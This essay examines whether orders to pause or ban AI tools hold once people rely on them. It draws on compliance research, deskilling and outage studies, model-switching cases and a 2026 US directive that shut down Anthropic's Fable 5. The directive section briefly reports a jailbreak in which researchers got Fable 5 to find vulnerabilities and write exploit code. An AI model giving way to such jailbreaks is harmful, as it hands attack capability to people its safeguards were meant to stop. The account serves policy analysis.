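# Do pauses on AI tools hold once people rely on them?

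## What it means for a pause to hold

A pause on an AI tool is an instruction to stop using, offering or developing it, at least for a time. Governments, employers and AI companies have given such instructions since OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, brought the technology into ordinary offices. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Other orders were meant to stop office workers and peer reviewers from using AI, or to remove Anthropic's model Claude from the Pentagon. In 2026 OpenAI paused its staff's access to one of its own models.

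Some people want to pause the development of much more capable AI. Past orders to stop using AI tools are the nearest thing we have to evidence of how that might go, because they show what people do when told to give up an embedded tool, meaning one that habits, software, contracts or staffing have come to depend on. This evidence needs careful reading because "the ban failed" can mean several things, a few of which can be true even if everyone obeyed.

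### Stop orders and control points

A stop order is any instruction to cease using, offering or developing an AI system, whether it comes from a government, an employer or the developer. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a "recall" and a "withdrawal", as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations already using it, or to disable it in their hands. A withdrawal aims only to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it could succeed completely without affecting existing users.

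Orders can also be partial. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, recommended that they build the capacity to restrict a model quickly for some users or some functions, as well as for everybody. Partial restrictions can be hard to apply in practice, and an order's effect can be broader or narrower than its wording. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown.

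A control point is the place where someone applies a stop order. The idea comes from earlier disputes over the internet. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, traced data through five stages: the computer that supplies it, that computer's internet provider, the middle of the network, the recipient's provider, and the recipient. He argued that the strengths and weaknesses of a government's intervention depend heavily on the stage at which it intervenes. The supplier is the natural place to start, because whoever runs the server can stop serving the data. That works less well when the suppliers are thousands of private individuals, and Zittrain's main case was a Pennsylvania law that instead required the recipients' internet providers to block illegal pornography.

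A stop order on an AI system can act on the provider's servers, on the network at a national border, or on what users do. It can also act through a supplier contract, a single agency's rules, or the developer's decisions about its own work, none of which depend on the path the data takes.

Which of these points exist depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider or a cloud partner controls, and whoever runs the servers can refuse any request. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on suitable hardware. Websites that distribute the files can take them down, which will deter casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Many businesses use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can cut them off, but they can then switch to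 another host or run the model themselves. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by less than a year, so they are also an obvious replacement when a hosted model disappears.

### Five outcomes that all get called failure

At a hypothetical surveying firm with eighty staff, the managing partner sends a memo on 1 March telling everyone to stop using a chatbot called Plume. She is worried about confidential client data and wants time to review how Plume's maker stores it. Five things happen over the following months.

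- One surveyor opens Plume on her own phone, through a personal account, and emails the results to herself. This is a workaround: she is still using the forbidden system.
- Her colleague gives up Plume and takes up a rival chatbot that the memo does not mention. This is substitution, and he has obeyed the memo to the letter.
- The memo lets the team that writes tenders keep Plume until the end of the year. Their use is an exemption, since the order itself permits it.
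- The IT department should have removed the Plume plug-in from the firm's word processor on 1 March and gets round to it on 20 April. This is delay. People went on using Plume after the deadline, though nobody set out to evade anything.
- In May the partner, tired of complaints about late reports, withdraws the memo with her review half finished. This is reversal: the order ends before it has met its stated aim.

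A journalist could fairly write "staff still using AI despite ban" about any of the first four, but they call for different remedies. Workarounds suggest that the firm chose the control point badly and might have done better to ask Plume's maker to close the accounts. Substitution is a fault in the scope of the order, if it is a fault at all. The partner granted the exemption herself. In a reversal, enforcement may have been working well when the person who gave the order lost the will to continue.

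Lifting a pause does not always mean reversing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company paused internal access to a model and later restored limited access under monitoring. Whether that pause held depends on whether it had achieved its purpose by the time access was restored, and the end date is not enough to determine that.

### Residual use

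Suppose the partner had stood firm and the memo was still in force in November. Staff were sending Plume 1,000 requests a week before the order and now send 1,200, so the memo appears to have been counterproductive.

But the firm has a second office in another town, of the same size and doing the same work, where the memo never applied. That office also started at 1,000 requests a week and has reached 3,000, because everybody's use of AI has been growing. Without the memo, the first office would probably have got there too. The useful figure is therefore

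residual use = use after the order ÷ use expected without the order

which here is 1,200 ÷ 3,000, or 0.4. The memo has removed 60% of the use that would otherwise have taken place, and a plain before-and-after comparison shows a 20% rise.

The ratio combines exempt use with breaches and lateness, and it leaves out substitution because it counts only requests to the forbidden system. If 300 of the 1,200 requests come from the tenders team, exempt use accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4, and breaches and lateness for the other 0.3. Suppose also that staff who gave up Plume now send the rival chatbot 1,500 requests a week over and above what the second office sends it. Total AI use is then 2,700 requests against an expected 3,000, or 90%. The order has cut the use of Plume by 60% but has barely changed how much the office relies on AI.

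Residual use depends heavily on the denominator, which nobody can observe. If the second office grew so fast only because it won a large contract, and the right expectation was 2,000, residual use is 0.6. Scholars of international law have faced this problem for decades. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defined a law's effect as the difference between a state's behaviour with the law and its behaviour without it, allowing for other influences. The best substitute for the behaviour that can't be observed is a natural experiment, in which a rule changes in one place but not in another that is otherwise alike.

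*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's block on ChatGPT using the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in output among Italians with the change among developers in other European countries, using the second group to estimate what Italians would have done without the block. The design is sound, but it measures code rather than use of ChatGPT, so it doesn't directly show how much use continued during the block. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, also warned that the Italian average mixes people who lost access with people who got around the block, which makes the effect of losing access look smaller than it was.

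### Holding on paper, and holding in fact

Even a residual use of zero would not prove that an order had worked. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguished compliance, which is a match between conduct and the rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule changes conduct in the desired direction. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties changed almost nothing. Governments in the former Soviet states met the pollution targets in their environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed. Raustiala warned against judging from such a snapshot, since the compliance would probably end once the factories reopened.

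Speed limits, by contrast, seem to slow traffic even though most drivers break them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months, although many of the fast drivers came from out of state. Meyer described all four combinations of high or low compliance with high or low effectiveness, and borrowed the legal scholar Peter Spiro's phrase "Perfect Compliance Fallacy" for treating individual violations as proof that a body of law has no effect.

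As in the whaling case, people can obey a stop order on AI without achieving its purpose. If all eighty surveyors drop Plume for a rival that stores client data just as carelessly, the memo has held completely but the data is no safer. An order against a tool that hardly anyone used will also look well obeyed. Kreitmeir and Raschky noted in their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the block. A developer could therefore obey the order in full and still write code with AI.

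An order that some people ignore can still be useful. If the partner mainly wants less client data leaving the building, cutting it by 60% is a real gain, because harm to privacy rises roughly in step with use. That isn't true of a danger that a single user could bring about. There, a residual use of 0.05 might be nearly as bad as no order at all, particularly if the people who ignore the order are also the ones it is most important to stop. A pause meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore fail at a level of noncompliance that would be tolerable for an office memo.

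### What the evidence tends to miss

The record is biased towards failure in one respect. People can report a breach, but when a worker reads the memo and stops using the tool, there is no event to report.

Surveys should correct for this, but they disagree widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reported that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Three months earlier, Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, had reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Deloitte's wording was broader, which should have raised its figure, yet that figure was about a seventh of the other. Differences in who answered may explain some of the gap. Neither figure measures residual use, because both count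 people who ever broke a rule, however often they did so.

AI use can look common or rare depending on whether we count people or tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used the chatbot at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 study submissions. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The count includes assistance that studies allowed, so it is an upper bound on rule-breaking with ChatGPT in that group.

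People also hide forbidden use, which creates an opposite bias. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Others took a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Researchers add the sensitive statement to some people's lists and estimate its prevalence from the difference in average counts. This gave 14%, too close to 11% to tell the two apart. But about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408 whose histories the researchers saw, about 43% of the whole sample had used it on a study, three to four times either survey estimate. This figure is rough, because the 408 volunteered their records and may not be typical, but it suggests that even anonymous methods can miss a good deal of use.

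Studies of students point the same way, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that they concealed AI cheating when asked directly. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) noted that self-reported estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. It asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and found a gap of about 30 points. Students may be playing down their own use, but they may equally be overestimating their peers' use, as the Californian public broadcaster KQED observed in its report on the study.

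Official reports deserve the same suspicion. The near-perfect record of compliance with whaling quotas looked less impressive after evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, as Raustiala acknowledged.

Very few of the stop orders aimed to prevent a catastrophe. Italy's regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Other orders grew out of procurement disputes or worries about fairness to people whose work was under review. A privacy regulator has no reason to object if programmers move to another assistant that handles data lawfully, so it doesn't try to stop them. The ease with which they moved is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government did try. Officials may also give up a privacy order more readily than one they believe is keeping people alive. The people under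 an order meant to save lives might take it more seriously too, though there is hardly any direct evidence on that.

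## Why a tool in daily use is costly to remove

A stop order is easy to obey in the week a tool arrives. It gets harder as people form habits around the tool, lose skills or never learn them, write prompts and agents for one model, connect it to other software, and sign contracts. Any replacement also needs approval. Habits and missing skills tie people to AI in general, while the other factors mostly tie an organisation to one supplier's model. An order that still allows rival models therefore causes quite different problems from one that bans them all.

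### How a tool becomes embedded

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to stop using them for four working days and keep diaries. All ten were in South Korea, and six were students. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and one stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. Web searches now felt laborious, and asking another person for help felt like an imposition, although two participants who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. For these users, stopping mostly meant lost time and annoyance, and some of the work was only postponed. A study of ten volunteers can't show how common these experiences are.

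Some programmers have turned down paid work to avoid working without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described an experiment begun in August 2025 that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. It paid them $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. An earlier version of the experiment had paid $150 an hour, so some of the reluctance may have been about money. In that version, tasks took about 19% longer with AI. METR thinks the tools have probably begun to save time since then, but it also found developers' own estimates of their gains unreliable, and people's wish to keep a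 tool depends on how much they believe it helps them.

A tool can also be hard to remove because its users lack the skill to work without it. Skill can fade when an expert stops practising, or fail to form because a beginner never has to practise. Most experiments concern beginners, and Fan (2026) reviewed them in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, a maths tutor built on GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but the students then did 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. Software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But in another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mainly among people who had asked it for explanations.

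Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users whose practice style suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached the rosters of elite contests. The loss seems to depend on whether people let the AI do the thinking for them. Those who do must relearn the skill, or learn it for the first time, when they stop using the tool. One of the Korean students said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could.

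An organisation that builds a model into a product develops its prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model, by trial and error around that model's quirks. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change of model affected Tursio, a company whose software turns plain questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. When the supplier retired that model, the same prompts passed 97.3% of tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Some of the failing queries contained invented column names or lacked instructions to sort the results.

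Other failures occurred because GPT-4.5-preview sometimes produced answers in a format that Tursio's programs couldn't read. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 up to 100%, but the staff also had to build a bank of 110 test questions and check it by hand. An agent, a program in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, can take more work to rebuild, as military users found when they lost their agents along with Claude.

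Contracts add costs in two ways. A firm that has paid for a year of a chatbot may get nothing back if it stops early, and a firm that sells a product built on a model has obligations to its own customers. Companies rarely publish these costs, so most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reported that 71% of 1,000 senior executives surveyed by IBM and the consultancy Oxford Economics expected difficulty in switching their main AI supplier or model. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives, and nearly three-quarters said that losing their AI supplier would disrupt daily operations or that they relied on it completely. IBM and Zapier both sell to firms that worry about lock-in, and neither figure measures what it costs.

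An organisation also has to approve the replacement. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the company's internal vetting ruled out many candidates over bias, licence terms, hosting costs or the country where the data would be stored. Eleven models passed the vetting, and five of those also passed tests of accuracy, speed and output format. Only one of the five was available in all the overseas regions Verint needed, and it couldn't process files, so Verint adopted a second model as well. A stop order that takes effect immediately leaves an organisation without a tool while it vets and tests replacements.

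### When obeying is worth it

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime like any other choice, in which people compare what they stand to gain with the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. The same reasoning gives a simple condition for obeying a stop order. A user obeys when

p × F + c ≥ v − s

where v is the value of the forbidden tool to the user and s is the value of the best permitted alternative. The right-hand side is therefore what the user gives up by obeying. The left-hand side is what disobedience costs: the chance of getting caught, p, times the penalty, F, plus the cost of the workaround, c.

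This example concerns one of the surveyors who received the memo about Plume, with all amounts in pounds per week. Her permitted alternative is to write reports from the firm's old templates.

| | Plume is new | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Plume (v) | £40 | £100 |
| Value of the templates (s) | £25 | £20 |
| Given up by obeying (v − s) | £15 | £80 |
| Chance of getting caught in a week (p) | 2% | 2% |
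| Penalty (F) | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Cost of the workaround (c) | £5 | £2 |
| Cost of disobeying (p × F + c) | £25 | £22 |
| Does she obey? | Yes | No |

After a year she uses Plume for more of her work and has a stock of prompts that suit it, so v has gone up. She is out of practice with the templates, which nobody has updated, so s has gone down. The workaround has become easier because she already has Plume on her phone. The firm's policing hasn't changed, but it no longer deters her.

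To make her obey through enforcement alone, the firm would have to nearly quadruple the weekly chance of catching her, to 7.8%, or raise the penalty to £3,900. It could instead approve a rival chatbot worth £78 a week to her. She would then give up only £22 a week by obeying, and the existing enforcement would be just enough. Or it could ask Plume's maker to close the accounts, which would work if closing them raised the cost of a workaround to £60 a week.

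For an organisation, the value of the alternative also depends on how long it expects the order to last. If a firm must spend £30,000 on new prompts, testing and vetting before it can use a rival, that comes to about £290 a week over a two-year order, but £3,000 a week over a ten-week one. A firm that expects an early reversal therefore has good reason to wait, ask for an exemption or lobby, and if enough firms do so, they may cause the reversal.

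The model leaves out other reasons people obey or disobey orders. They may obey out of loyalty, because they agree with the aim, or because they dislike cheating. They also disobey orders they think are wrong, even when obeying would be easy. Oh and colleagues chose participants who relied heavily on chatbots and offered each only about $48 for completing the study, yet ten of the eleven recruits followed the protocol well enough to stay in the analysis. The recruits had volunteered, though, and knew they would get their chatbots back after four days.

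Norms at work can also favour the tool. One participant's professor had told him to use a language model to get his paperwork over with. The inequality also leaves out avoidance. METR's developers could stay away or withhold a task, and many did. An office worker's nearest equivalents are resigning and letting the work pile up.

### Whether experts lose their skill

If experts lose their skill while they have AI, s falls, and a late stop order does more damage than an early one. In the best-known measurement of this loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the camera image. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

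The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

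This was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that no adjustment could remove. The analysis included age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before they had any AI, and the reason is unclear. Their skill may have declined further than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

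A Norwegian trial came closer to imitating a stop order because it took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

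Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, and suggested that the loss may disappear once the AI is removed. If so, taking a tool away completely could do less harm to unaided work than rationing it. The Norwegian result doesn't show whether they are right, because the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI and so may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced ones took part for about two years, and practice alone would have improved their work over that time.

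### When ChatGPT goes down

An outage takes a tool away from all its users at once, for reasons unrelated to what any of them is doing. That makes it a natural experiment, as the Italian block was for programmers' output. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US share trading during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall appeared only about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was sharper for companies that had released news that day.

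Other studies found similar effects. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) found that private investors traded 5.6% less during outages, even when days with company news were excluded. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) described research in which private investors' trades began to follow an AI's reading of market sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped doing so during outages. The findings differ on who relies on the tool most, since Cheng and colleagues found larger falls among professional investors.

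These figures measure dependence only in the first hours of an outage. That is too short a time for users to approve a rival or relearn a task, and they can wait for the service to return, so some of the missing trades may have taken place later. A 10% fall is also surprisingly large for a chatbot then less than a year old. Many users now have a second assistant to turn to. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more, although the sample leaned towards people comfortable with technology.

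### How easily one model replaces another

Older business software is hard to leave because each product has its own commands and file formats. Language models accept instructions in ordinary language, so a prompt written for one will usually run on another, though how well it will work is uncertain. In one encouraging case, Verint tried three ways of adapting its Claude prompt to one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than leaving the prompt alone. Casey and colleagues concluded that the original prompt "generalizes surprisingly well" and expected the new system to match or beat the old one at lower cost.

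Prompts tuned closely to one model are less dependable on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that moving such prompts to other models lowered accuracy on a logical inference test by an average of 1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that one tuned prompt improved the performance of all seven other models, while another made five of the seven worse.

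Companies also get regular practice at replacing models, because suppliers keep retiring them. Verint replaces a model about once a year, and Tursio once had only three months' notice. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through a single connection. The most used model there typically kept its lead for only a few months, and the ten most popular models at the end of 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier. Some customers switched between models from the same supplier, as when users of Anthropic's Sonnet models moved to the next Sonnet.

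The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Few of them therefore had a second model handling many requests when the first became unavailable. That may be changing, as Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that businesses are turning to software that picks a model for each query, and that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

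Records of what firms did deserve more weight than executives' predictions of difficulty. But most of these firms moved to a newer or cheaper model when it suited them, or with months of warning, and a stop order may not let them choose the timing or give them that much notice. Easy switching also raises s only if the order still permits a comparable model. If the managing partner forbids every chatbot, the surveyor has to go back to the old templates, and how hard it is to obey depends on how quickly she can get used to them again.

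## Switching a model off at the provider

If the company that runs a hosted model refuses every request, even users willing to defy a stop order can't use the model. Anthropic did this with its two newest models in June 2026, on the orders of the US government, and nearly all use of them stopped within one evening. But the models were three days old and came back in under three weeks, so the case shows much more about how well a provider can enforce a pause than about how people cope without a tool they rely on.

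### The evening of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models it released on 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block requests that could help a cyberattack.

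Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

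Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at about 8:50 pm, according to a notice preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed at 9:26 pm, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). It told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant the same day. Vercel, whose gateway connects programmers to models from many companies, also cut off Fable 5 for everyone, according to its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. Anthropic needed these firms' cooperation because a cloud partner that acted slowly could have left the models available to its customers, though there is no sign that any of them did so.

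### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough to comply with the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have broken the order each time a foreign engineer in Seattle opened Fable 5, and the ban also covered its own foreign employees. To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic needed to know every user's legal status, and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

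Business customers made this harder still, since one corporate account can serve staff from a dozen countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, described selective enforcement on a shared cloud service as impractical and a global shutdown as the easiest option. Anthropic also faced possible criminal penalties for serving a foreigner, but lost only revenue and goodwill by cutting off Americans.

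Two weeks later, the government showed that a narrower order was possible. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) described a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) noted that the permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Checking whether an organisation is on a list is far easier than checking the nationality of everyone who works there.

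Anthropic obeyed at once even though the government's legal authority was doubtful. The Commerce Department often tells American firms by private letter that they need a licence for a particular sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that such letters usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment bound for specific customers in China, and called the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's parameters or code, and the Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

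The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But export rules let firms show foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original. The Harvard Law Review essay argued that the mere possibility of distillation should count for no more than the possibility of such reverse engineering. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive. The dispute did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic was unwilling to risk prosecution while a court decided.

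### Whether the danger justified the order

Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no further details, but the company understood the immediate worry to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

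David Sacks, co-chair of a White House advisory council, defended the order in a post quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," he wrote, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon that needed regulation.

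Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing leading models if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks". He acknowledged that no other departments had reviewed the decision, but said the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

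Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, then despite the order, foreign spies could still get from other models everything this jailbreak would have given them. The result doesn't fully answer Sacks, because someone who finds one gap in the safeguards may later find a wider one. But Anthropic also says that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times much the same. A government that fully accepted Sacks's argument would therefore struggle to say when any such model could safely come back.

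### What kept running

No report suggests that anyone kept access to Fable 5 through a cloud partner. Sessions already under way seem to have failed too, but the source for this is a minor trade site, The State of AI (*The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5*, 2026).

Some users kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost the access Anthropic had offered it. The directive named only the two newer models, so Cisco and Dragos were not evading it.

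It is less clear how much access US government agencies lost. In the days after the order, officials and executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some National Security Agency analysts had lost Mythos 5 but that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Both reports could be true if the Financial Times's sources meant Mythos Preview. A few agencies may also have kept Mythos 5 longer than the public did.

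### The terms of the return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, with access through AWS, Google and Microsoft to follow. For the first week, most paying subscribers could use it for up to half their weekly allowance. After 7 July they had to buy credits. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

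It is hard to say whether this was a reversal. A US official had told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off, and by that standard the pause lasted until it had served its purpose. But the letter was about foreigners, and they got Fable 5 back too. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about them. Pressure from industry may have helped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that two days after the ban began, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government asking for it to be lifted.

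### What customers used instead

Most customers probably moved to another Claude model, and some did not have to do anything. The software company Notion let its customers build agents that ran on Fable 5. Pulsetic (2026), a service that tracks outages, recorded that Notion switched these agents to Opus 4.8 on the night of the order and closed the incident nearly 19 days later.

The best figures on wider use come from the OpenRouter marketplace. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, counted the tokens (short chunks of text) that customers sent to each company's models. The order came just over halfway through the second week.

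| Week in June 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's models (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

If Anthropic had kept its share from before Fable 5 came out, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week without the order. It actually handled 92% of that, or 85% of what it would have handled at its launch-week share. Almost no use of Fable 5 remained, but total use of Anthropic's models was only 8% to 15% below what one might have expected.

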